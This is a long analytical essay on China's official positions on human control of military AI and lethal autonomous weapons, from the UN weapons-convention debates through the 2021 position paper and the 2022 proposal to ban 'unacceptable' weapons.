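# China's human control principles for military AI, from the 2021 position paper to 2026

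## The debate before 2021 and China's first positions

Since December 2021 the Chinese government has stated in official papers that weapon systems using artificial intelligence (AI) must stay under human control. It has also declined to endorse three non-binding international texts on military AI with similar language: a US-led political declaration of 2023, a "blueprint" from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a declaration from a 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. The background to both the principle and the refusals is an older UN debate about autonomous weapons. Chinese diplomats first spoke in that debate in May 2013, and by 2019 they had taken positions on most of the questions that came up again later.

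### Weapons that choose their own targets

Diplomats call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, defines them as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation, but states have agreed on no binding definition. Some governments think no such weapon exists yet, while others think armies already have them.

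An anti-tank artillery round that delegates examined in Geneva in 2018 shows how both positions can be held in good faith. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the crew chooses only the target area, over which the round releases two submunitions. Each carries heat and radar sensors that can scan a circle 200 meters across. A submunition attacks if its sensors detect a target and destroys itself if they don't. No one can call it off after release. The round had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states, and the official who presented it argued that its precision left a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead.

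The dispute over such weapons is partly legal. International humanitarian law obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Critics doubt that a machine can make these judgments, and they ask who would be responsible for a wrong one. Many also object to a machine deciding to kill, however well it performs. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that in 2019 the United States and Russia argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so improve compliance with the law.

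Virtually every state that spoke in Geneva in April 2018 called for keeping human control over weapons, according to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations that seeks a ban treaty. Governments disagree about how much control is needed, and when. "Human control" requires that people keep authority over a weapon system but leaves the degree and timing open. "Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard that requires a person to understand and decide on the use of force, not merely be present. The campaign (2018) wanted this standard to apply to the selection of targets, the decision to engage them and each individual attack.

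The adjective "meaningful" matters because a person can be present and still control very little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, argues that time pressure and complexity may leave military oversight more formal than meaningful. Richard Moyes (2019), in *Article 36 statement on human control to the UN discussions*, discussed a related distinction between "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, and "control in use". The anti-tank round does well on control by design because its makers narrowed what it can attack and lawyers reviewed it. How well it does on control in use depends on what counts as an attack. A person decided on the attack if it is the firing of the round, but not if each submunition's strike is a separate attack.

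Diplomats never agreed on a phrase for human control. By the end of the 2018 meetings, the chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, had collected four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns from the delegations. These can be combined into 192 different phrases, such as "ensuring sufficient human supervision" and "preserving meaningful human control".

### The forums and their rules

The subject first came up at the UN in 2013, when the Human Rights Council took it up as a human rights question. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, pressed governments to treat it as a disarmament matter, and sixteen countries supported taking it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW, which now has 128 parties, consists of a framework and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and the parties can add more. China has repeatedly cited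 the 1995 protocol, which bans the use of lasers designed to blind, as a model.

Talks under the CCW began in 2014. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, to states outside the treaty as observers, and to UN agencies and campaigners. It cannot make law and reports to the parties, who meet once a year. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the parties also hold a larger review conference every fifth year.

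Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so one objector can hold up everyone else. In 2019 almost all states wanted the GGE to meet for 30 days over the next two years, but Russia alone wanted 20. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. The consensus rule is a greater obstacle to a treaty. The Arms Control Association reported that the parties, at one of their annual meetings, could not even agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument.

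The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, includes all UN members and can pass a resolution by majority vote even if a few members object. Its resolutions are non-binding recommendations. Since 2023, governments have also met outside the UN at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the organizers draft a text and each government chooses whether to endorse it. China can decline to endorse a summit text but cannot block it, as it can in the CCW.

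### Who speaks for China, and with what weight

The Foreign Ministry leads on this subject, through its Department of Arms Control in Beijing and an ambassador for disarmament affairs who speaks in Geneva. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) lists the ambassador, Li Song, at that year's GGE with two Foreign Ministry officials, an expert from the Defense Ministry, and an official from the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which oversees the arms industry. The armed forces were thus represented in the delegation, but the Defense Ministry also has its own spokespeople, and a diplomat's statement in Geneva is weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army intends to buy or build.

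China sets out its views in three kinds of document. A position paper states the government's views, usually for a particular meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issues them routinely; its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China* for the 2018 General Assembly session covered world politics in general. An initiative is a proposal to other governments, which may voice support but have nothing to sign or ratify. The information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issues white papers, which therefore carry more political authority than a single ministry's paper but are not legislation.

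None of these documents is a treaty. A state can bind itself under international law by a public declaration, as the International Court of Justice held in the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases after France had announced an end to its atmospheric tests, but the court looked for a clear intention to be bound. In its papers on autonomous weapons, China mostly states what it "supports" and what all states "should" do, which is hard to read as an intention to be bound. The papers' weight is political, since they put on record a position that others can quote back to China. China (2025) also cited its earlier position papers in a working paper for the CCW, listing them as part of a "responsible and constructive approach" to military AI.

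### From a protocol to a ban on use

China presented its first substantial position at the CCW's review conference in December 2016. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the one on blinding lasers, on humanitarian grounds. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, thought they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It also argued that they would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. China did not think states' own legal reviews of new weapons could solve these problems, because reviews differ from country to country and their results are not binding. Governments that regarded existing law as sufficient disagreed.

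The same paper contains two lasting reservations. China wanted agreement on definition and scope first, including how to distinguish automation, autonomy and remote control. It also saw a military use for these weapons in places under nuclear, biological or chemical threat.

China wrote in the paper that the human role needed "a strict definition", and that "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'" could not take its place. This rejected both the United States' preferred phrase, "human judgment", and the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". The objection has some force, given Gill's list. But China offered no strict definition of its own in the paper, and demanding one gave it grounds to hold back from any text based on either phrase.

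Ray Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported that most states regarded a binding instrument as the best option by the time the GGE met in November 2017. China's next paper, in April 2018, nevertheless omitted its earlier support for such an instrument. Elsa Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the two texts and found that China now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". China also warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI, and defined LAWS very narrowly. It used that definition again in 2022 to specify the weapons it considers unacceptable.

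On April 13, the last day of the meeting, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate and conclude a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked how far the ban would go, the delegation answered that China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production. Wareham recorded no reason for the limit. Her campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of countries calling for a ban, which had grown to 26. The other permanent members of the UN Security Council, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, all rejected any move to negotiate new law.

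A ban on use alone would still allow a state to research, test, build and stockpile autonomous weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons, and several of its parties kept large stocks for decades. China confirmed this limit to use aloud in April 2018, but its 2016 paper had already referred to a protocol on "the use of LAWS". The existing protocol on blinding lasers prohibits use and transfer without expressly prohibiting development or production.

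Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, suggested motives that China had not stated. She noted that on the day of the announcement the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. She suggested that Beijing wanted to keep its options open while publicly siding with the states that sought a ban, and possibly to put pressure on militaries whose societies are more sensitive to public opinion. She related this to the army's doctrine of "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain an adversary. These motives are inferred from circumstances, and Kania presented much of it as a possibility. She also gave a reason to take part of the Chinese position at face value. In her view, an army that prizes centralized command has little desire for weapons it cannot control and was unlikely to use them.

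Later scholars have concentrated on the definition. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found that China repeatedly supported a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons concerned. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, is harsher, calling the criteria on which China based its support "technologically and logically implausible". This criticism is stronger than the criticism of China's motives because it doesn't require guessing what Beijing wanted. If hardly any real weapon meets the definition, a ban on using such weapons changes little.

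China's objection to "meaningful human control" may have softened in the same year. Gill's summary of the 2018 talks includes the view that states must take measures against indiscriminate harm from "a breakaway from human control", and that this requires them to elaborate and clarify "meaningful human control" and "human judgment". Gill did not say which delegation held this view, but China's April paper, as quoted by Kania, used nearly the same words about a breakaway. If the view was China's, China had moved from rejecting the two phrases to asking what they meant.

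### Expert opinion and the 2019 guiding principles

Chinese specialists wrote more freely than the diplomats about why limits would be hard to agree on. One example is *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications*, a discussion paper that the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published in July 2019. The paper is expert opinion and does not commit the government. The association held that human soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers, and that the hardest part of human-machine collaboration is ensuring that people can take over at any time. It saw an urgent need for a legal framework for military AI, starting with a definition that would separate mines, drones and missiles by their autonomy. It listed several open questions, including how to guarantee human judgment and human control over the machine.

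In its military analysis, however, the association wrote that in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, people can only rely on intelligent weapons to fight each other autonomously. It added that once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrive, war may move so fast that autonomous combat is "the only way out". It compared AI to electricity, which no one could forbid a country to use, and thought an agreement to control algorithms was unlikely given relations between the major powers. The paper does not explain how a human could always take over in a battle too fast for humans, and the official Chinese texts of these years do not address the problem.

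The CCW's GGE drew up ten "possible" guiding principles in August 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW parties, including China, adopted the set by consensus that November.

The first of the eleven principles is that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. People must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states must ensure accountability through "a responsible chain of human command and control". The principle added in 2019 concerns human-machine interaction, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use complies with the law. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. They should consider safeguards against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation,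 make risk assessment part of design and testing, and consider how the technology might help to uphold the law. Under the remaining three principles, states should not describe machines as if they were people or hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and should regard the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject.

These commitments are thin. The states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and Article 36 (2019), the British organization for which Moyes spoke, observed that a year of talks had added only one paragraph. The principles also do not explicitly require "human control" of a weapon. Earlier GGE reports had used the phrase, but according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the group dropped it as a stand-alone term from its 2019 report at the insistence of the American delegation, which considered "control" open to contradictory readings. Two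 years later, China made "human control" one of its own demands.

The principles suited China well enough, because the protection for peaceful uses matched its April 2018 warning about impeding AI and the last principle kept the subject in the CCW, where nothing passes without China's consent. In the First Committee on October 25, 2019, China praised the group's work and called the CCW "the appropriate venue", in a statement that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reproduced in *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019). China told the committee that LAWS were a future concept and did not yet exist. It still thought a legally binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines", but said all parties should first agree on definition and scope. Under a consensus rule, requiring that agreement first lets any party, including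 China, delay a treaty for as long as it disputes the definition.

In September 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) noted that China was again suggesting the blinding-laser protocol as a model. Li Song brought the next Chinese paper to the CCW in December 2021, and it covered military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) reported it as China's first proposal for regulating the military applications of AI.

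## December 2021: the position paper on military AI

Li Song presented the paper on December 13, the opening day of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. Ma Shengkun, a deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, had already previewed it at a Tsinghua University forum on December 4 and 5. He recommended regulating military AI from the perspectives of international law, ethics, technology and governance. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American defense research organization CNA, recorded his remarks.

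The paper came at the end of a disappointing year for the GGE. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that the experts met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, and hoped to give the review conference substantial recommendations. Most delegations wanted to name "human control" as the standard, but others, including Canada, Israel and the United States, objected, and the group did not adopt the term. China therefore demanded human control just after the experts had failed to agree on the phrase.

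UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the text as a working paper of the conference, in English only. Any delegation can circulate a working paper without the others' approval. The best guide from that week to the Chinese wording is Li's six-point summary of the paper in Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021), a report on the website of the state-run newspaper Global Times. The summary clarifies several awkward phrases in the English.

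### Eight subjects

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is less than a thousand words long. It opens with an introduction on the risks of military AI, followed by eight paragraphs of recommendations, each on one subject.

The paragraphs on strategic security and military policies are about power between states. China asked countries, "especially major countries", to develop and use military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage", and to avoid miscalculation and escalation. It accepted that states would keep developing advanced weapons and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities", but said they should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's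 sovereignty and territorial security.

On law and ethics, China wanted new weapons to comply with international humanitarian law and states to reduce collateral casualties and prevent misuse and indiscriminate effects. It also wanted states to "put people's well-being front and center". Li's summary uses the phrase *yi ren wei ben* here, which later English texts usually translate as "people-centered". The 2021 paper listed this principle with the ethical ones, separately from the demand for human control. In the same paragraph, China asked states to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which largely lets each country apply its own.

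The paragraph on technological security covers the reliability of AI systems, human control over weapons, and data. China wanted states to restrict "the military use of AI data", which would be hard to put into practice. Megha Pardhi, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in India, pointed out in Asia Times that an army can use a model trained on civilian data. China also asked for "self-restraint" in the paragraph on research and development, which contains the clauses on human-machine interaction, responsibility and training.

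On risk management, China recommended "tiered and categorized regulation" but did not say what the tiers should be or give examples of them. A government might put software that schedules truck repairs in a low tier and a drone that picks its own targets in a high one. China also warned against the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences and asked states to limit proliferation.

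On rule-making, China called for dialogue among governments, companies, researchers and international organizations that would lead to "a universal international regime" and norms "based on broad consensus". It did not ask for a treaty, although in 2019 it had said a binding instrument on fully autonomous weapons was necessary. On international cooperation, it asked developed countries to help developing ones with governance and defended every country's right to technological progress.

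The paper does not use the word "autonomous". China widened the subject from one contested class of weapons to all military uses of AI, and so avoided the question of definition that had delayed the GGE for years.

### The control clauses

Five clauses deal with the human role. None is legally binding, since China introduced the whole list with the words "China calls for the following", but their wording varies considerably in strength.

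| Clause | Who should act | Strength | Stage | What China left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control" | No one named | "must" | Not stated | Which systems, and how much control |
| "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time" | No one named | A duty to try | "at any time", presumably once the weapon is operating | Who can stop the weapon, and what happens if contact fails |
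| "necessary human-machine interaction" | Countries | "need to" | The weapon's entire life cycle | What is necessary, and who judges |
| The human as "final subject of responsibility" | Countries | "need to" | Not stated | Which person, and responsible to whom |
| "necessary training for operators" | Countries | "need to" | Not stated, but by implication before use | What operators must learn |

China used "must" only three times in the paper, for human control, the effort to ensure suspension, and data security, all in the paragraph on technological security. Elsewhere it mostly wrote "need to" or "should". The emphasis on control looks deliberate, but the English sentence on human control does not assign the duty to anybody. Li's summary in Chinese is a little clearer about who is responsible. Li said states should strengthen their ability to assess and manage AI and so "ensure" (确保) that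 the weapons stay under control, which makes control a result that governments have to bring about. Li also said "always" (永远), which is missing from the English sentence.

The adjective "relevant" is the hardest word to interpret. China did not explain which weapon systems are relevant or who decides. The text better supports a broad reading, in which the phrase refers to weapons that use AI. A narrow reading would let each government choose which of its weapons need human control, so the rule would restrain no one. China also wrote "relevant weapon systems" twice in the paragraph on law and ethics, where the phrase most naturally means the AI weapons under discussion. Li's summary uses "AI weapons" (人工智能武器) in the sentence on control. Two years later, a military spokesman repeated the sentence almost word for word with the phrase 有关武器系统, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's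 *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). In official Chinese, 有关 often means only "concerned" or "in question".

"Relevant" is thus probably a stiff translation rather than a deliberate loophole. It can still serve as a loophole, because China did not define an AI weapon either. A missile that uses image recognition to find a ship in the last seconds of flight might or might not count as one. A program that recommends targets to a commander is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the sentence on human control may not cover it, even if the commander approves nearly everything it recommends.

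The 2021 position paper also leaves "human control" undefined, although China had demanded "a strict definition" of the human role in 2016. The omission matters because governments were arguing about the degree of control, and those on either side could endorse China's sentence. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a Tsinghua University report on the coalitions in this debate, found that the CCW's parties disagreed considerably over both how humans should exercise control and how much control is necessary.

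Around the same time, PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, ran an article predicting that AI would cut the cycle from observing to acting down to seconds, according to a summary by CNA. Machines would gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while people kept planning, final decisions and "top-level control". Under this arrangement, an officer could approve a plan and leave the individual strikes to machines. The officer would have some control, but campaigners who want a person to decide on each attack would not accept it as meaningful human control. One newspaper article doesn't establish army policy, but nothing in the position paper rules out such an arrangement.

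China also put human control under technological security, not under law and ethics. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and the quality that the English text calls "manageability" is *kekongxing*, literally "controllability". The paragraph is mainly about keeping a machine from doing what its owners don't want, a worry that China had already raised in 2018 when it wrote of a breakaway from human control. Many of the states and organizations that press for human control start from a different concern. Bruun reports that Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), among others, argued in 2021 that the law requires value judgments which no one may delegate to a machine. A weapon that reliably attacks whatever its commander wants attacked would satisfy the concern with safety but not the objection about judgment.

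The clause on human-machine interaction is the most specific about timing, since it covers the "entire life cycle" of a weapon, from design through testing to use. It is also the least new. The GGE's 2019 principle on such interaction already referred to the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, and China told states in nearly the same terms to consider "the combat environment and the characteristics of weapons". But the 2019 principle tied the interaction to compliance with the law, whereas China called only for "necessary" interaction without saying what it was necessary for. Compliance with the law appears two paragraphs earlier in the paper instead. The reference to the combat environment can also loosen the requirement, since a navy could argue that a vessel operating underwater, where radio barely works, needs less interaction than a drone over a town.

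The English phrase "final subject of responsibility" is clumsy, but its meaning is fairly clear. It translates 最终责任主体, the party that ultimately bears responsibility, a phrase that appears in *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China's 2025 submission to the UN, which looks back on the 2021 paper. Under this principle, no government could excuse an unlawful strike by blaming the software. But the clause assigns responsibility to 人类, human beings in general. It doesn't settle whether the operator, the commander, the programmer or the official who approved the purchase should answer for a mistake, and each could plausibly blame the others. China asked states to set up an "accountability mechanism" but didn't describe one. In 2016 it had expected that holding anyone accountable for autonomous weapons would be hard, and in 2021 it didn't explain how states could overcome that difficulty.

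Responsibility also differs from control. An army can decide in advance that the officer on duty will answer for whatever a weapon does, even if the officer had no realistic chance to influence it. This would satisfy the clause on responsibility without ensuring human control. The clauses therefore work properly only together, and the weakest of them, the clause on control, limits what the others can achieve because it does not define control.

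The 2025 submission also corrects an oddity in the layout of the English paper, which puts responsibility and operator training under "research and development", as if they applied only in the laboratory. The Chinese heading is 研发操作, "research, development and operation", where operator training makes sense. But China did not say what the training should achieve. It could teach operators to recognize when a system is wrong, or to act on its advice faster. The PLA Daily article called for officers to practice with AI decision tools partly so that they could seize the first opportunity in combat, and training for that purpose would also satisfy the clause.

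### Stopping a weapon and deciding to fire it

The suspension clause comes closest to a technical requirement. A weapon that a human can suspend "at any time" needs a command that halts it and a working link to a person who is paying attention. The anti-tank round that delegates examined in 2018 would not meet this requirement, because no one can stop its submunitions after release.

China softened the suspension clause by attaching "must" to "efforts". Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which a state breaches if the result does not come about, from an obligation of conduct, which it meets by trying properly. The clause resembles an obligation of conduct, so a state whose drone flies on after losing contact could reply that it had tried to keep the link open. Some softening is reasonable, since enemies jam radio links and no engineer can promise that a signal will always get through.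 China could have asked that weapons break off an attack when they lose contact, but it did not address the case. An article on the Chinese military's website, which CNA summarized that month, instead recommended that drones at sea be able to act independently if they lost contact with other forces. The suspension clause was missing from Li's six points as Huanqiu reported them, though a summary that short had to leave things out.

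A person who must order each strike has more control than one who can only stop it, even if the stop button works perfectly. If a weapon attacks unless someone stops it, inattention, a jammed signal or confusion leads to an attack, whereas the same failures lead to no attack if the weapon must wait for an order. Suppose an operator watches ten drones, each of which takes eight seconds from spotting a vehicle to hitting it, and the operator needs fifteen seconds to tell an ambulance from an army truck. An operator who can only stop the drones must either halt them on suspicion or let them strike vehicles that no person has identified. If the drones need the operator's order to fire, they have to wait the fifteen seconds.

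The difference also affects responsibility, because someone who orders a strike has made a judgment about a target that others can examine afterward, while someone who fails to stop one may never have looked at the target. In its May 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) wanted limits on how long, how widely and on what scale such weapons operate, so that people could exercise judgment and control over specific attacks. Separately, it wanted effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. China's paper includes a version of the demand for deactivation but nothing about specific attacks.

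The power to stop a weapon is still useful because circumstances can change after it is launched. A bus may turn into the street, or the targeted soldiers may surrender. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. They cannot do this with a weapon that cannot be halted. China's paper does not mention this rule, but its suspension clause would help armies comply with it.

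### Control beside sovereignty and technology

Besides the clauses on human control, the paper contains complaints about the distribution of power and technology. China did not name the United States but obviously directed some of the language at it.

The appeal against "absolute military advantage" would most restrict whichever country is ahead. South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* gave the phrase as "absolute military superiority" and quoted Li as opposing the use of AI to obtain it. A country that is catching up can seek an advantage in many areas without coming near an absolute one, and China did not say when an advantage becomes absolute. Similarly, Beijing would presumably not apply the clause against undermining "the sovereignty and territorial security of other countries" to a war over Taiwan, which it regards as part of China.

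Pardhi thought the statement that AI must never be a tool to start a war resembled China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. She thought such a promise about AI might not be credible, because the military use of AI is so hard to define. She also noted that most current applications help with decisions, simulations or precision and typically cannot start a war. Her doubt is reasonable, because an army can use AI to plan an invasion and then start the war with ordinary missiles, and it would be difficult to prove the AI's role. She also inferred from the word "proliferation" that China views AI as a weapon of mass destruction. This goes too far, since the GGE's 2019 principles already mentioned the risk of proliferation and diplomats also use the word for small arms.

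In the paragraph on cooperation, China opposed "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and called for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology, without giving examples. Li (2020) had already denounced "technological decoupling" and a "technological cold war" as bullying in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*. China was probably objecting to American measures against Chinese companies. The US government had blacklisted SenseTime, China's largest AI company, in 2019, so American firms needed a license to export technology to it. On December 10, 2021, three days before Li presented the paper, the US Treasury also banned American investment in SenseTime and accused it of enabling abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, CNA reported. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded.

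This demand is in tension with another one in the paper. China wanted states to limit the proliferation of military AI and also to remove barriers to technology, but the same chips and algorithms have both civilian and military uses. The United States could therefore justify an export ban as non-proliferation, even if China called it a man-made barrier. Li's 2020 speech suggests how China reconciled the two demands. He wanted non-discriminatory export controls, with all countries taking part, to keep dangerous technology from extremists and terrorists. On that view, controls aimed at another state's army are illegitimate. The United States could hardly have accepted this, whatever it thought of human control.

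The paper was not an agreement for governments to sign, so a government that liked the clauses on human control could quote them and ignore the rest. But China presented human control as part of an argument about strategic stability rather than as a separate humanitarian question. The paper's appeal to major countries to be prudent comes before any mention of a human operator.

### First reactions

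Li himself called the paper a first, as Xinhua reported, and added that it was also the first of its kind under the CCW. State media repeated the claim for days. China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), an opinion column, added that the aim was to keep AI from becoming a new field for an arms race. CCAS's *China Presents Its Position Paper on Application of AI in the Military*, a summary by an Indian research center, says the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, presented the paper as part of an effort to "actively lead" international security governance.

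Whether the position paper was the first of its kind depends on what "of its kind" means. States had been submitting papers on autonomous weapons to the CCW for years, including China in 2016 and 2018, but a paper on military AI as a whole was more unusual there. Outside the CCW, China was not first. NATO's defense ministers had adopted an AI strategy with principles of responsible use on October 21, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had published guidelines on November 15 for applying the department's ethical principles to the design and purchase of prototypes. Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Tsinghua paper on how China and the United States might cooperate, compared the Chinese text with these two Western ones and saw all three as signs that managing AI's effect on international stability would be a major issue in the next phase of global governance.

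In its paper, China addressed its recommendations to "countries" in general and did not say what the People's Liberation Army would do to follow them, whereas the Pentagon unit's guidelines concern the unit's own projects.

The harshest early criticism came on December 28, when the technology news site The Next Web published *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021). The article called the paper "gibberish" and objected that it didn't mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The headline was correct, since the paper prohibited no weapons, not even the use of fully autonomous ones, which China had said in 2018 it wanted to ban. But the article read the paper carelessly, quoting the paragraph on law and ethics and overlooking the sentence on human control, which, taken literally, does restrict such machines. It also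 claimed that neither China nor the United States had any rules on the matter, although the Pentagon had since 2012 required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Its evidence for Chinese military plans came from Colonel Yuan-Chou Jin, whom it misidentified as a Chinese military leader when he in fact taught at Taiwan's National Defense University and was describing an adversary.

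Pardhi made the criticism more carefully, suggesting that the paper's caveats might make it meaningless in practice because "artificial intelligence" covers many technologies and civilian and military uses overlap. She advised taking any Chinese talk of regulation "with a grain of salt", because AI is central to the army's plans for future war. The paper gave mutual trust, strategic stability and humanitarian concerns among China's reasons for seeking regulation. Pardhi suggested that Beijing might also fear that it could not catch up with its rivals, or might expect its army to be ready by the time states agreed on rules. She considered it unlikely that the army had already reached the level it wanted. These guesses imply different views of China's military prospects, and she offered no direct evidence for any of them. Her observation that China wanted to appear responsible and to shape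 the rules is better supported, since Chinese officials and newspapers said much the same in more flattering terms.

The reply to the critics is that China meant the paper to start a discussion and that a list of prohibitions would have been premature. On December 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said the paper aimed to promote the idea of "smart for good", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). He also wanted countries to seek consensus through dialogue and build a system in which all take part, according to Zhao's China Daily report, *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (2021). Pardhi accepted part of this defense, crediting China with leading a discussion that would need years to produce rules.

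In January the state broadcaster's English channel, CGTN, linked the position paper to the work of Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two researchers at an American think tank who had recommended confidence-building measures for military AI (*'Confidence-building measures' needed for military application of AI*, 2022). These are steps that states take alone or together to build trust and prevent unintended war. The link is loose, because the passages CGTN quoted were about military AI in general rather than China's proposal, and the proposal's only confidence-building measure is "policy dialogue and exchanges". It does not include, for example, an agreement to notify other states of tests.

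The defense explains the paper's form better than its content. A text that many governments are supposed to discuss can't settle every definition in advance, and China did describe its aim as consensus. But a government that wants to open talks usually offers the others something to debate, such as a draft definition of control or a list of weapons for the strictest tier. China offered neither, and it did not propose a date or forum for the talks. The critics judged the paper as if it were a regulation, a standard that almost any diplomatic position paper would fail. China had put on record that people must control weapons that use AI, in stronger words than it used for most of its other demands, but it had not said what would count as losing control. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the GGE, opens with a section on regulating military AI,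 which begins with the 2021 paper's sentence that AI-related security governance is "a common challenge for mankind".

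## 2022: which weapons China would ban and which it would allow

In 2022, China returned to autonomous weapons, which it had avoided in 2021, and proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" ones and regulate "acceptable" ones (China, 2022). It first circulated the text as an "unofficial translation" in July, when the GGE met in Geneva. The UN issued the same wording as an official document on August 9.

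China's argument for two classes starts from what it called the "killing chain", which runs from observation through orientation and decision to action. A weapon can be autonomous at some of these stages without having indiscriminate effects. A reconnaissance drone that flies itself, for example, raises no humanitarian concern as long as its autonomy plays no part in killing. China concluded that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defenses and even their right to use the technology peacefully. It also wanted the GGE to discuss only weapons with a lethal payload, because a broader subject would bring more disagreement and make any outcome less likely.

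### The five features

China listed five "basic characteristics" of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- lethality, meaning "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means"
- autonomy, meaning that people neither intervene nor have control at any point while the weapon carries out its task
- impossibility of termination, meaning that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation"
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
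- evolution, meaning that the device learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations"

The list comes from China's April 2018 paper, as quoted at the time by Kania, and the wording has hardly changed. "Indiscriminate effect" became "indiscriminate killing", and the list now refers to the impossibility of terminating the operation rather than the device. But China used the list differently. In 2018 the five features defined LAWS as a whole, so a weapon without them did not count as LAWS. By 2022 they defined only the worst part of a larger category, and China accepted that states should regulate the rest. This was a modest concession, because each government would decide how to regulate its own weapons.

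China's wording is unclear, but the better reading is that its proposed ban covers only weapons with all five features. China wrote that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, but in the next paragraph it proposed a ban for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". If any one feature were enough, lethality alone would make every armed autonomous weapon unacceptable and leave almost nothing in the acceptable class. If all five are required, the words "not limited to" could make the ban narrower still, since any further feature would be another condition to meet. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, also reads the five as cumulative in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). However, while China said that weapons with all five features clearly carry grave risks, it never said that a weapon with four is acceptable.

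China proposed the ban cautiously, writing that the international community "could consider" working toward a legal instrument to prohibit such weapons, following the example of the protocol on blinding lasers. It neither repeated nor withdrew its April 2018 statement that the ban would apply only to use.

China acknowledged that the list was unfinished by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". Evolution is the harder of the two to measure. Delegates in 2018 worried that a machine able to learn might redefine its own targets, according to the United Nations summary of that year's debate. China did not say whose expectations a weapon must exceed to meet this criterion, and its designers may expect behavior that surprises the soldiers who use it. China also did not say how far the behavior must exceed expectations, and most systems that learn occasionally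 do something unexpected.
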